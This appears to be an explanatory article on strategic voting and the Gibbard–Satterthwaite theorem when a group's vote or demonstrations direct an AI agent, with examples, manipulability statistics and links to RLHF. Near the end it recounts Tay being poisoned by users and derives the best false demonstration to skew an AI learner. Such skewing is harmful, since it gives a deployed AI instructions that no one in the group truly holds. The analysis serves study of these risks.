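# Strategic voting when an AI will carry out the group's decision

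## How a group directs an AI by vote, and what the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says

A voter votes strategically by casting a ballot that differs from their true preferences to get a result they like better. Strategic voting is a central topic of social choice theory, the field of economics and philosophy that studies how groups turn many preferences into one decision. The theory applies unchanged when a group votes on what an AI system should do next and the AI does it.

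The members of a group vote on a list of options, such as three spending plans that an AI agent with access to a charity's accounts could carry out. Each member submits a ballot that ranks the options from best to worst. A voting rule, which is a fixed method, turns the ballots into one winning option, and the AI carries it out. If no human decision comes between the count and the action, this is automatic execution.

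An honest ballot states the member's true preferences, and a misreport is any ballot that differs from them. A misreport is profitable if it leads to an outcome the member truly prefers to the one their honest ballot would have produced. A group that relies on the count has an interest in honest ballots because, if enough members misreport, the AI receives an instruction that reflects preferences nobody holds.

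Groups already steer AI systems by pooled input, though not usually through a ballot this simple. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues discuss two cases in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. When those people disagree, the training combines their preferences in an opaque way. The second is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Ganguli and colleagues. Constitutional AI trains a model to follow a written list of principles. The developer's researchers wrote the list in earlier work, but the collective version produces it through a procedure with many participants.

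In both cases, people's input affects what the model does only after a long training process. Conitzer and colleagues also sketch a design that comes closer to automatic execution. When a user sends a prompt, the system generates many candidate answers, and a model predicts how each person in a representative sample would rate them. A voting rule then picks one answer, which the system returns at once. The voters are simulated, so the design still differs from a board whose members cast their own ballots.

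### A board of five and one false ballot

Suppose a board of five must choose among options A, B and C. Three members truly rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The board uses the Borda rule, under which each ballot gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third. The option with the most points wins, and a tie goes to the option earlier in the alphabet.

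| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One A, B, C member reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A, on the tie-break |

On honest ballots B wins by a point, although three of the five members prefer A. If one of those three swaps B and C on their ballot, B loses the point it would have had for second place. A's total stays at 6, because the member had already given A the maximum score, so A and B tie and A wins the tie-break. The member gets their favourite instead of their second choice, so the misreport benefits them. The member is also pivotal, meaning that their ballot changes the outcome.

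No one can detect the misreport from the ballot, because a board member could sincerely rank the options A, C, B. A clerk who audits the count will find five valid ballots and a correct sum.

### Other rules, other misreports

Strategic voting can also pay off under rules that, unlike the Borda rule, don't let a member hurt a rival option by ranking it low. Two common examples are plurality and instant-runoff voting. Under plurality, each member's top option gets one vote, and the option with the most votes wins. Instant-runoff voting, also known as the single transferable vote when there is one winner, begins with the same count. It then removes the option with the fewest first places, passes each of that option's ballots to the next surviving option on it, and repeats until one option remains. Under either rule, a member's rankings below their favourite have no effect as long as the favourite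 is still in the running.

The three rules can each pick a different winner from the same ballots. In *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, lecture slides by Mehlhorn, Cembrano and Shahkarami (2025), nine people choose a lunch. Four rank salad, pizza, burger; three rank burger, pizza, salad; two rank pizza, burger, salad. Plurality picks salad with four votes. Instant-runoff eliminates pizza, its two ballots go to burger, and burger beats salad by five to four. The Borda rule picks pizza with 11 points, against 8 for each of the others. So whoever chooses the rule may be choosing the outcome, even if everybody votes honestly.

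Under plurality, too, a member can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose two members rank A, B, C, two rank B, A, C, and one ranks C, B, A, with ties going to the earlier letter as before. On honest ballots A and B have two votes each, C has one, and A wins the tie. A is the last choice of the member who voted for C. If this member votes for B instead, their second choice, B wins by three votes to two. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, opens with a smaller example of the same kind, in which three voters each favour a different option. Voters in a general election do the same thing when they abandon a candidate who has no chance in order to keep out a worse one.

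Instant-runoff would have removed that temptation. It eliminates C, transfers C's ballot to B, and elects B on honest ballots. But it creates a similar temptation in a different group of five, where two members rank A > B > C, two rank B > C > A, and one ranks C > A > B. On honest ballots, C has the fewest first places and is eliminated, its ballot transfers to A, and A beats B by three to two. That is the worst outcome for the two members who rank B first. If one of them instead reports C > B > A, A and C have two first places each and B has one. B is then eliminated, its remaining ballot transfers to C, and C beats A by three to two. By ranking C above their favourite, B, that member gets their second choice instead of their last.

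### The theorem and its conditions

One could go on trying rules in this way, repairing one misreport and finding another. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that the search has no good end. It covers every voting rule that meets four conditions:

- The rule always returns exactly one winner.
- Chance plays no part, so the same ballots always give the same winner.
- At least three options can win, in the sense that for each of them some set of ballots would elect it.
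- Members may submit any ranking of the options.

Any strategyproof rule of this kind is dictatorial. A rule is strategyproof if no member can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, whatever the others do. Formally, let f(P₁, …, Pₙ) be the option that the rule picks when the n members submit the rankings P₁ to Pₙ. The rule is strategyproof if, for every member i, every set of rankings and every other ballot Qᵢ, a member whose true ranking is Pᵢ likes f(P₁, …, Pᵢ, …, Pₙ) at least as much as f(P₁, …, Qᵢ, …, Pₙ). A rule is dictatorial if it always picks one fixed member's favourite among the options that can win. Conversely, every dictatorial rule is strategyproof, because the dictator gets that favourite by reporting truthfully and the other members cannot affect the result.

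Textbooks state the third condition differently. In Conitzer and Walsh's version, a rule for three or more options must be dictatorial, manipulable, or "imposing", meaning that some option never wins on any set of ballots. Demuynck (2026), in *Lecture 2*, instead assumes unanimity, meaning that an option wins if everybody ranks it first. These differences hardly matter for a strategyproof rule. An option that can never win can be removed from the list, because where members rank it cannot affect the outcome under a strategyproof rule. Unanimity then follows from the other assumptions, as the proof below shows.

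The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that choose a single winner, but it also applies when a board votes on a shortlist and an AI picks from it predictably. Some rules for choosing shortlists are strategyproof in certain senses. However, Conitzer and Walsh point out that once any fixed procedure selects one option from the shortlist, the rule and the procedure together form a rule with one winner, so the theorem applies to the combination.

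The theorem's result might not apply to a group if one of the other conditions fails. The voting rule may use a lottery, a case that *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) examines separately. Members' preferences may also follow a pattern that rules out certain rankings, as when each member wants a budget close to their own ideal figure. And a vote between two options is safe, for a reason that the proof makes clear.

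Changing the form of the ballot does not get around the theorem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result about voting from a wider one about game forms. A game form specifies the moves open to each player and the outcome of every combination of moves, but not how much the players like the outcomes. Gibbard showed that only a trivial game form can guarantee that, whatever preferences the players have, each has a dominant strategy, a move that is best whatever the others do. Voting systems that use scores out of ten, lists of approved options or several rounds are all game forms. By inference, so is a meeting in which members type instructions in their own words and software turns them, in a fixed way, into one of three or more actions.

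The philosopher Michael Dummett and the political theorist Robin Farquharson published the conjecture behind the theorem in *Econometrica* in 1961. They thought it unlikely that any voting procedure could make insincere voting always useless, but they said so only in passing, as Salles notes in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published a proof in 1973. The economist Mark Satterthwaite had reached the result independently in a doctoral thesis that year, according to Eichinger (2009), in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*, and published it in 1975 after reading Gibbard's proof. In 1984 Dummett gave a different kind of proof, based on regions, boundaries and paths.

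*Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) gives a proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that the proof assistant Isabelle checks line by line, so the mathematics is not in doubt. The proof derives the theorem from an older one by Kenneth Arrow about rules that must rank all the options for the group, not just pick a winner.

### Why the theorem holds, and where two options escape it

Demuynck follows a proof that Arunava Sen published in 2001, first proving the theorem for two members and then adding the others one at a time. The two-member case contains the main idea. Suppose Kim and Lee are choosing among options A, B and C, using a strategyproof rule under which each option can win.

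The first step is to show that the rule has a property called monotonicity. If A wins and Kim then switches to a ballot on which everything that was below A is still below A, A must still win. Suppose B won instead. If Kim's old ballot ranked B above A, a member whose true ranking is the old ballot would gain by submitting the new one. If the old ballot ranked A above B, so does the new one, and a member whose true ranking is the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one. In both cases a member gains by misreporting, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies to Lee and the other options.

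Monotonicity has two consequences. First, if Kim and Lee both rank A first, A wins. We know that A wins on some pair of ballots, and it still wins if both members move it to the top and reorder the options below it in any way. Second, an option cannot win if both members rank the same other option above it. Suppose B won although both ranked A higher. Moving A to the top of both ballots puts nothing new above B, so B would still win. But both members now rank A first, so A must win, which is a contradiction.

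Now suppose Kim reports A, B, C and Lee reports B, A, C. C cannot win, because both rank A above it, so the winner is A or B. Assume it is A (if it is B, swap A with B and Kim with Lee in what follows). Next, suppose Lee reports B, C, A instead. C still cannot win, because both rank B above it. B cannot win either, because then if Lee's true ranking were B, A, C, Lee would gain by misreporting it as B, C, A. So A wins even though Lee ranks it last. No other ballot from Lee could rank A lower, so by monotonicity A wins whenever Kim ranks it first, whatever Lee reports.

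So far, Kim can only force A. To extend that power to B, suppose Kim reports B, A, C and Lee reports C, B, A. Kim could get A by ranking it first, so a strategyproof rule must choose something Kim likes at least as much as A, which leaves A and B. Both members rank B above A, which rules out A. B therefore wins, even though Lee's favourite is C.

We can now repeat the earlier argument with different letters. B still wins if Kim reports B, C, A, because B stays on top of Kim's ballot. Suppose Lee then reports C, A, B. A cannot win, because both voters rank C above it. C cannot win either, because then a Lee whose true ranking was C, B, A would gain by reporting C, A, B instead. So B wins even though Lee ranks it last, and hence B wins whenever Kim ranks it first. Exchanging B and C in these two paragraphs shows that Kim can also force C. Kim therefore always gets the option Kim ranks first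 and is the dictator.

With two options, the argument fails at the step showing that Kim, who can force A, can also force B. That step needs ballots on which both members prefer B to A but disagree about what should win, which is possible only if there is a third option. (The third option enters Demuynck's proof at a similar place, when the two members trade favourites.) Consider the rule "A wins if at least one of the two members ranks it first". Kim and Lee can each force A under this rule, but neither can force B, so there is no dictator. The rule is also strategyproof, because a member who wants A gets it by ranking it first, and a member who wants B would make A win by doing the same. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof for a similar reason with any number of members, though cutting a longer list down to two has its own drawbacks.

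Demuynck extends the result from two members to larger groups by treating two members as one. If members 1 and 2 must submit the same ballot, the rule becomes a rule for a group smaller by one. This smaller rule is still strategyproof and unanimous, so by the previous stage it has a dictator. If the dictator is one of the other members, strategyproofness makes that member a dictator of the full rule as well. If the dictator is the pair, suppose members 1 and 2 vote separately again while everyone else's ballots stay fixed. They now face a two-member rule, so one of them must be its dictator. That dictator is the same whatever ballots the others submit. Otherwise, some third member could switch the dictator between members 1 and 2 by changing their own ballot, and would in some case profit by misreporting.

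### What the theorem leaves open

Five members can rank three options in 6⁵, or 7,776, different combinations. If the voting rule meets the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and has no dictator, the theorem guarantees that in at least one of these combinations, a member can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. It doesn't distinguish a rule that rewards misreports in a handful of combinations from one that rewards them in thousands, a difference that could matter to a group choosing a rule.

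The theorem also doesn't establish that anyone will notice a chance to gain by misreporting. A rule is strategyproof only if honesty is best against every possible set of other ballots, but a real member faces one set and often has only a vague idea of it. The board member who demoted B needed to know, or at least guess, that B was ahead of A by no more than a point. In the three-voter example by Conitzer and Walsh, the strategic voter likewise knows or strongly suspects how the others will vote. A member without such knowledge may see no reason to misreport, and some members may refuse to misreport even when they see that they would gain.

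A misreport that benefits the voter who makes it does not have to do harm. On the board of five, the false ballot changed the winner from B to A, which three of the five members prefer. Conitzer and Walsh use "manipulation" only as a technical term for a strategic misreport, and they grant that voters who abandon a hopeless candidate may only elect the one who would have won an instant-runoff count. They still think there are good reasons to discourage manipulation, including the advantage it gives well-informed voters.

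The theorem applies whether a civil servant, a committee secretary or an AI agent carries out the winning option, because it concerns only the members' preferences, their ballots and the rule that connects ballots to outcomes. Those outcomes must be the ones members really face. If an AI is told to "carry out plan B" and predictably weakens the plan, members will vote with the weakened plan in mind, and the rule they face is the voting rule combined with the AI's behaviour. The theorem applies to that combination as long as at least three different results remain possible. If the AI's behaviour varies at random, as the output of language models commonly does, the result depends partly on chance, and the version of the theorem for lotteries applies instead.

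If the AI carries out the winning option as written, it can therefore neither create nor remove the basic incentive to misreport. It can change how much members stand to gain, since an outcome that is certain to take effect may be worth more effort to influence than a recommendation that somebody could still ignore. AI may also make strategic voting easier, if the same kind of system that carries out the decision can tell a member which ballot to cast. It can also change the consequences. On the board of five, swapping two letters on one ballot would make the AI start work on plan A, with nobody left to ask whether the ballots were sincere.

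## Testing a voting rule for profitable misreports and the harm they do

A group choosing a voting rule needs to know how often a member can gain by misreporting their preferences, and who loses when that happens. If there are few members and few options, a computer can calculate the frequency by trying every possible ballot.

### Trying every ballot

An analyst first fixes the voting rule, including how it breaks ties, and writes down each member's true ranking of the options. This list of rankings is called a preference profile. The analyst counts the honest ballots to find the winner. For each member in turn, the analyst then recounts with every other ballot that member could cast, keeping everyone else's ballot honest, and records each one that elects an option the member truly prefers to the honest winner. The profile is manipulable if any ballot is recorded.

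On the five-member board, a member who truly ranks A, B, C has six possible ballots. If the other four vote honestly, the counts are:

| Ballot | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A, on the tie-break |
| B, A, C | 5 | 8 | 2 | B |
| B, C, A | 4 | 8 | 3 | B |
| C, A, B | 5 | 6 | 4 | B |
| C, B, A | 4 | 7 | 4 | B |

Ranking the options A, C, B is the only misreport that benefits this member, and the same is true for the other two members who favour A. The two who favour B already get their first choice, so they have nothing to gain from misreporting.

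If ties went to the later letter, B would win the 6–6 tie and the profile would pass the test. For this reason, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) treat the tie-breaking order as part of each election in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, which uses the same enumeration to mark ballots cast by language models.

The test also assumes that the member knows how the others will vote. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) calls this generally unrealistic but reasonable for a small committee. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022) makes the same point about hiring panels, where a member can ask colleagues over coffee how they plan to rank the candidates. Even then, the test counts chances to gain by misreporting, not how often members take them. In a laboratory experiment with the Borda rule, Kube and Puppe found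 surprisingly little manipulation, even among participants who knew they were better informed than the rest.

### From one case to a rate

A single profile provides little evidence about a rule, so a tester can draw many at random, run the test on each, and report the share of profiles that are manipulable, the mean gain to the member who misreports, and the mean loss to everyone else. A sample of 10,000 profiles gives the share to within about one percentage point.

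Five members and three options need no sampling, because a computer can go through all 7,776 profiles. If every profile is equally likely and ties go to the earlier letter, the share in which at least one member has a profitable misreport is:

- 2,220 profiles, or 28.5%, under the Borda rule
- 1,800 profiles, or 23.1%, under plurality
- 720 profiles, or 9.3%, under instant-runoff voting

Under all three rules, a successful misreport in a group this small moves the result up exactly one place in the member's own ranking. The result moves from third to second or, under the Borda rule only, from second to first.

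One can measure the loss by scoring the old and new winners with the Borda points that each member's true ranking gives them. On the board, the false ballot changes the winner from B to A. The member who cast it gains a point, the other two A supporters gain a point each, and the two B supporters lose two points each, so the other four members have a combined net loss of two points. Across all cases in which a member can gain by misreporting under the Borda rule, the other four's combined loss averages 1.5 points. It is never more than two points, because one ballot can overturn only a very small lead.

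Smith (1999), in *Manipulability measures of common social choice functions*, also studied small groups with a single manipulator, using four measures. The Borda rule was especially manipulable when the manipulator knew the other members' preferences.

The work of testing grows quickly with the number of options. A member can rank five options in 120 ways and ten options in more than 3.6 million, so for long lists the tester needs a method that skips ballots that cannot benefit the member.

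### Which preferences to assume

The figures above are based on the assumption that every ranking is equally likely for every member, which theorists call impartial culture. This assumption is convenient, but it describes a group with no shared views, so close results are common. A single ballot can change the outcome only when the result is close.

Suppose instead that A, B and C are a small, a medium and a large budget, and that nobody ranks the medium one last. If the four remaining rankings are equally likely, the Borda rule is manipulable in 200 of the 1,024 possible profiles, or 19.5%, down from 28.5% for a group of the same size.

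A tester can choose among several other models. *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (2010) draws some of its profiles from an urn, returning each ballot with extra copies, so later members tend to agree with earlier ones. It also samples real voting records. Records of a group's own past votes are probably the best guide to its next one, provided that members voted honestly, because otherwise the test starts from preferences that some members never had.

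### Why group size matters

On a board of five, one member is often pivotal. Under the Borda rule, if all rankings are equally likely, a given member can gain by a misreport in 744 of the 7,776 profiles, or 9.6%. Using a normal approximation, that share is about 0.9% in a group of a thousand and 0.03% in a group of a million. The share of profiles in which at least one member can gain falls from 28.5% in the group of five to a little under 3% in the group of a thousand and less than 0.1% in the group of a million.

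This happens because the gap between the top two options tends to grow with the square root of the number of members, while a single false ballot still narrows it by only one point. The pattern extends beyond the Borda rule. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) cites a general result that the proportion of profiles one voter can manipulate approaches zero as the number of voters grows.

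If the members lean one way, a lone misreport becomes useless even sooner. With a hundred times as many members as the five-member board, 300 rank A, B, C and 200 rank B, C, A, so B beats A by 700 points to 600. A member who demotes B reduces that lead from 100 points to 99.

A large group directing an AI can still be vulnerable, because members can act together. If 100 of the 300 A supporters demote B, the totals are 600 each and A wins on the tie-break. Even on a board of ten, with six A supporters and four B supporters, the rule passes the single-member test but fails once two members cooperate. B leads by 14 points to 12, and two false ballots create a tie, which A wins.

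### Testing for coalitions

The test can also check whether a group of members could change their ballots together, while all other members keep their honest ballots, and elect an option that everyone in the group prefers to the honest winner. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, calls a profile coalitionally manipulable if such a group exists.

Group size still matters if coalitions are small. Durand cites a result by Lirong Xia that, for many standard rules under impartial culture, the chance that at most k manipulators can succeed grows in proportion to k divided by the square root of the number of voters, until it levels off. By that measure, about 45 coordinated members in a group of 10,000 have roughly the same chance of success as one member in a group of five.

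When coalitions can be any size, a larger group of voters can be more vulnerable to strategic voting. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) estimated how often some coalition could gain by misreporting its preferences under eight voting rules. The table gives the rates for four of these rules in elections with three candidates. Minimax compares the candidates in pairs and elects the one whose worst defeat is smallest.

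| Rule | 9 voters, all rankings equally likely | 99 voters, all rankings equally likely | 99 voters, spatial model | US survey data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 14% | 16% | 3% | 3% |
| Minimax | 35% | 95% | 20% | 28% |
| Plurality | 39% | 95% | 21% | 29% |
| Borda | 59% | 99% | 45% | 55% |

The spatial model places voters and candidates at random in a four-dimensional space, and each voter prefers candidates who are closer. The survey data come from respondents who rated American politicians between 1968 and 2008.

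Under impartial culture, the Borda rate rises from 59% to 99% as the group grows. The winner's lead grows only with the square root of the group's size, while the number of members who prefer a rival grows in proportion to the size. In the spatial model, group size has only a modest effect. A longer list of options raises the rate under every rule in the table. With six politicians in the survey data, the rates are 22% for instant-runoff, 57% for minimax, 70% for plurality and 92% for Borda.

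Coalitions can combine their ballots in too many ways to test them all, so Green-Armytage wrote a separate algorithm for each rule. A simpler method is to take each losing option in turn, have everyone who prefers it to the winner under honest voting rank it first and that winner last, and recount. Across the eight rules combined, this plan worked in 94% to 97% of the cases in which any plan did. It is a poor test of instant-runoff, where it found only about two-thirds of these cases.

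Durand uses a simple model to explain why the rates vary so much with the assumed preferences. Each voter adopts one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random, so θ measures how strongly the electorate leans one way. Every rule has a critical value of θ below which some coalition can manipulate the result in almost every large electorate, and above which this is possible in almost none. With three options, the critical value is 1/4 for the Borda rule, 1/7 for plurality and minimax, and zero for instant-runoff, so under instant-runoff any lean at all makes almost every large electorate safe from manipulation. With five options, the Borda value rises to 1/2.

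The model is crude, but it predicted fairly well how the rules would compare on real preferences. Durand tested it on more than 11,000 profiles derived from Netflix ratings and 10,000 from political elections. Instant-runoff's rate stayed below 12% in the Netflix data with anywhere from three to eleven options. The veto rule, which elects the option with the fewest last places, came close to the maximum rate in both datasets with five or more options.

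Not every study ranks the rules this way. *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules* (2019) found the veto rule much less manipulable than plurality or Borda with four or five options. That study assumed that every possible split of the voters among the rankings is equally likely, whereas Durand started from a different assumption. *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* (2022) warns against extrapolating from any such index to a rule in general. Instant-runoff had low rates with every source of preferences that Green-Armytage and Durand tried, so that finding deserves more confidence than the position of the veto rule.

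The rate alone also doesn't show how many people must cooperate. On the board of 500, the A supporters need a hundred accomplices who keep to the plan, whereas on the board of five one member can act alone without telling anyone. *A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules*, by Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson, proposes a measure that reflects both how common manipulating coalitions are and how large they have to be. The single-member rate is probably more relevant for a group that votes in secret and cannot easily organise, while the coalition rate is more relevant for a group with established factions.

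### Whether a successful misreport does harm

The false ballot leaves the five-member board with an option worth 6 Borda points on the true rankings instead of one worth 7, so the board is worse off by that measure. But three of the five members rank the winning option first, so anyone who thinks a majority should prevail will see the misreport as correcting the result.

Rankings alone cannot settle this, because they don't show how strongly members feel. Suppose each member values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0. If the A supporters value B at 0.9, B is worth 4.7 to the board and A is worth only 3, so electing A is a clear loss. If they value B at 0.2, B is worth 2.6 and A is the better choice.

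The members who value B at 0.2 also have the most to gain from demoting it. This mechanism underlies the simulations in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007). In each simulated vote, 201 voters chose among three candidates. They had only noisy information about one another's preferences, and they misreported their own when the expected gain outweighed the risk of electing someone worse.

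Lehtinen ran 2,000 votes for each set of assumptions and counted how often the candidate with the highest total utility won. Strategic voting made that candidate win more often in almost every setup. Candidates with intense support tended to gain strategic votes and lose few, so the misreports carried information about intensity that honest rankings leave out. The benefit remained even when one group of voters with the same ranking always voted honestly. But strategic voting made it less likely that the winner was a candidate who would beat every rival in a head-to-head majority vote. People who doubt that one person's satisfaction can be added to another's may consider this result more important than the gain in total utility.

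Ianovski and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with a different set-up. One voter knew all the other ballots and misreported as effectively as possible, while everyone else voted honestly. Most of the groups had ten members. Across 15 rules and several measures of welfare, the effect was, in their words, "almost always negative". Plurality was a partial exception, because the manipulator often improved its results, but those results were usually so poor that this is little reason to use it. In a simulation based on the rankings of skating judges, who largely agreed about the best performance, a lone manipulator remained a threat under the Borda rule until the panel had about 50 members.

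These results are compatible. In Lehtinen's simulations, many voters misreport based on poor information and their misreports partly cancel out, whereas in the other study one skilled voter faces no opposition. A small board directing an AI looks more like the second case, particularly if one member can predict the vote better than the others.

The damage may still be modest. Ianovski and colleagues report that *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012) simulated Borda votes with preferences modelled on an Irish election and found that the loss to honest voters never exceeded 5%. Manipulators succeeded mainly with candidates who already had broad support.

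### Dishonesty, unequal skill and trust

Some people object to all misreports as dishonest, whatever the result. Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, reply that this objection treats two kinds of behaviour as one. A supporter of a hopeless candidate who votes for the better of the two front-runners wants that front-runner to win and is only taking account of what is feasible, which they call sincere manipulation. Moving C above B in order to elect A is insincere, because the member does not want C. The false ballot on the five-member board would therefore fail even their lenient standard. They also prove that under plurality, whenever a group can gain by a misreport, it can gain by a sincere one, so it never needs an insincere one.

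Dowding and van Hees then respond to five objections to strategic voting from Mark Satterthwaite's doctoral thesis: it rewards skill, wastes effort on finding out what others want, encourages people to hide their preferences, makes representatives' voting records misleading, and makes results hard to predict. They answer mainly that unequal information causes these problems, not manipulation itself. To vote strategically, a voter has to learn how the rule works and what other people think, and a democracy should welcome both. They add that people can gain from hiding their preferences even in a vote between two options, for example by making the other side so confident that its supporters stay at home.

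This defence works better for a national electorate than for a board. Members of a small board can discuss the options without being rewarded for outguessing one another. A manipulable rule also turns unequal information into unequal power, even if the unequal information may be the underlying problem. Under a strategyproof rule, a member who knew everybody's ballot in advance still couldn't gain by misreporting their own preferences.

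Misreports can also damage trust in the vote. Durand notes that honest voters may regret their honesty on learning that another ballot would have served them better, and that this could undermine confidence in the result. On the five-member board, an A supporter who votes honestly and sees B win by one point has this reason for regret. If that member misreports next time, the others have less reason to assume that any ballot is honest.

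The remaining objection is that misreports give false information about what members want. In the case of elected representatives, Dowding and van Hees reply that constituents need to know how their representative voted, not what the representative privately thought. This assumes that nobody will later use the ballots as evidence of private preferences.

### When the AI uses the ballots as evidence

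The winning option rarely settles every detail. A spending plan may not say what to do with leftover money or if a supplier withdraws. An AI agent that carries out the plan and has access to the ballots could reasonably consult them to work out what the members would want. The harm described here is an inference from how such an agent might work, not an experimental finding.

Suppose all three A supporters on the board see the same chance to gain by misreporting and rank the plans A, C, B. A still wins, with 6 points against 5 for C and 4 for B. The AI starts on plan A and finds that part of it is impossible, so it turns to the runner-up for guidance. On these ballots the runner-up is C, which also beats B head to head by three votes to two, even though all five members actually prefer B to C.

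The three members got the winner they wanted, and an ordinary count would have ended there. But the AI also read the rest of each ballot, so it filled the gap in plan A with something from C, although every member of the board would have chosen B. A group can avoid this by telling the AI to use the ballots only to identify the winner and to ask the members about open details, but this puts a human decision back into the process.

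## When the AI learns preferences from comparisons or demonstrations

An AI agent that consults old ballots to settle an open detail is guessing what the members want. A group could rely entirely on such guesses by dropping the ballot and having the AI learn the members' preferences, either by watching them do the task or by asking them which of two results they prefer. Members could still misrepresent their preferences, even with no ranking to fill in. Their actions would still determine what the AI does, which is all that an impossibility theorem of this kind requires.

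### Why dropping the ballot does not help

Gibbard's wider theorem on game forms covers every such procedure that doesn't involve chance. If at least three outcomes are possible and no member can force whichever one they like, then at least one member has no dominant strategy for some preferences they could hold. With those preferences, their best move depends on what the others do, so they have a reason to guess what the others will do and adapt.

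A richer procedure can't prevent strategic behavior any better than a vote can. Suppose some learning procedure gave every member a dominant strategy for every possible ranking of the outcomes. A clerk could then collect the members' rankings and make each member's best move for them. This would be a strategyproof voting rule, because giving the clerk a false ranking could never get a member a better move. With three or more possible outcomes, the rule would have to be dictatorial.

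As a simple case, suppose the five-member board scores the options out of ten and the highest total wins. The three A supporters give A 10, B 5 and C 0, and the two B supporters give B 10, C 5 and A 0. B wins by 35 points to 30. If one A supporter lowers B's score to 0, A and B tie at 30 and A wins the tie-break. This member can lower B without promoting C, which the Borda rule would require.

Learned systems often behave partly at random, but allowing randomness adds few procedures that remove the incentive to vote strategically. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the theorem to procedures that produce lotteries. If every member always has a dominant strategy, the procedure is a random mixture of procedures that let only one member influence the result and procedures that allow only two results.

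### False demonstrations

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies the 1978 theorem to an AI that learns from several people's demonstrations. Each person performs a task once. The AI infers what the group values from all the performances together, then acts on it. Since the number of possible performances is finite, the setup is a game form, and no group would accept any version that always gives people a dominant strategy.

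The paper also shows how to find the best false demonstration. Many learning methods describe a demonstration by its features, such as the hours spent on each kind of work, and train the AI so that its own expected features match the average across all demonstrations. A member who wants the AI to have the features φ* should therefore choose the demonstration whose features φ make this quantity as small as possible:

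‖φ − (Nφ* − S)‖²

Here N is the number of members and S is the sum of the features in the other members' demonstrations. The term in brackets is the demonstration that would make the average equal the member's target. The member calculates it and gives the closest demonstration the task allows, which is a least-squares problem.

Suppose five members each spend a 40-hour week showing an AI agent how to run a charity's office. Four of them spend 10, 15, 15 and 20 hours on fundraising. The fifth thinks 20 hours is right, but an honest demonstration would leave the average at 16. To raise it to 20, the fifth member has to spend the whole week on fundraising, since 5 × 20 − 60 = 40.

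A computer can find the best false demonstration in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the task. Fickinger and colleagues' method took very little time on a small grid world with two demonstrators. Finding the exact best one requires knowing the other demonstrations, just as the A supporter on the board needed to know that B's lead was small. But someone who knows only that they want more fundraising than their colleagues do can still tell which way to exaggerate.

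The paper's real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' messages. In less than a day, pranksters trained it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages. They wanted entertainment, not a say in a shared decision, so the case is only loosely comparable to a board's. It still shows what can happen when people know a system is learning from them and face no penalty for exaggerating.

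### When a demonstration has consequences for the member

The member who fundraises all week leaves the rest of their job undone. Fickinger and colleagues use consequences like this to get around the theorem. In their model, a member maximises the value of what the AI does plus β times the value of their own demonstration, where β measures how much the demonstration's direct consequences matter to them.

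In the simplest case, a demonstration is a single action and every value is a whole number from 0 to M. A member who gives a false demonstration directly loses at least one unit, multiplied by β, and can gain at most M from the AI's later behaviour. If β is greater than M, honesty is therefore always best, whatever method the AI uses to learn. If values need not be whole numbers, β must exceed M divided by the smallest gap between a member's best action and the next best. β may then have to be very large, because a member who is almost indifferent between two actions loses almost nothing by faking a preference.

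Even a smaller β reduces the incentive to misreport. Consider a plurality vote with three voters, three options and random tie-breaking, in which each voter's values for the options add up to 1. A false vote can benefit a voter only if the other two voters split between this voter's second and third choices. An honest vote then leads to a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for the second choice elects it. The false vote is better if the second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true in one third of the space of possible preferences. With β = 1, the voter also receives the value of the option they vote for, as if voting for a project meant working on it, and the share falls to one ninth. A voter who values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would misreport without this added value but not with it.

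A board directing a powerful AI probably couldn't use this. In the grid world, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above about 100. If the AI controls a charity's accounts, members probably care much more about what it does with the money than about the week they spent demonstrating, so β is likely to be below 1.

Honest demonstrations also leave out compromises. If one member values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the second action has the highest total value, but neither member would demonstrate it.

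### Why learning from comparisons resembles a Borda count

The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to learn from people's comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It gives each option x a score u(x) and assumes that people prefer option a to option b with probability e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)). The developer finds the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely, then trains the AI to produce high-scoring results.

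Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this procedure ranks options in the same order as the Borda rule. The orders match because the fitted scores reproduce how often each option wins its comparisons, so an option that wins more often gets a higher score. On the five-member board, if every member compares every pair, each option takes part in ten comparisons. A wins six of them, B seven and C two, the same as their Borda points in the original count.

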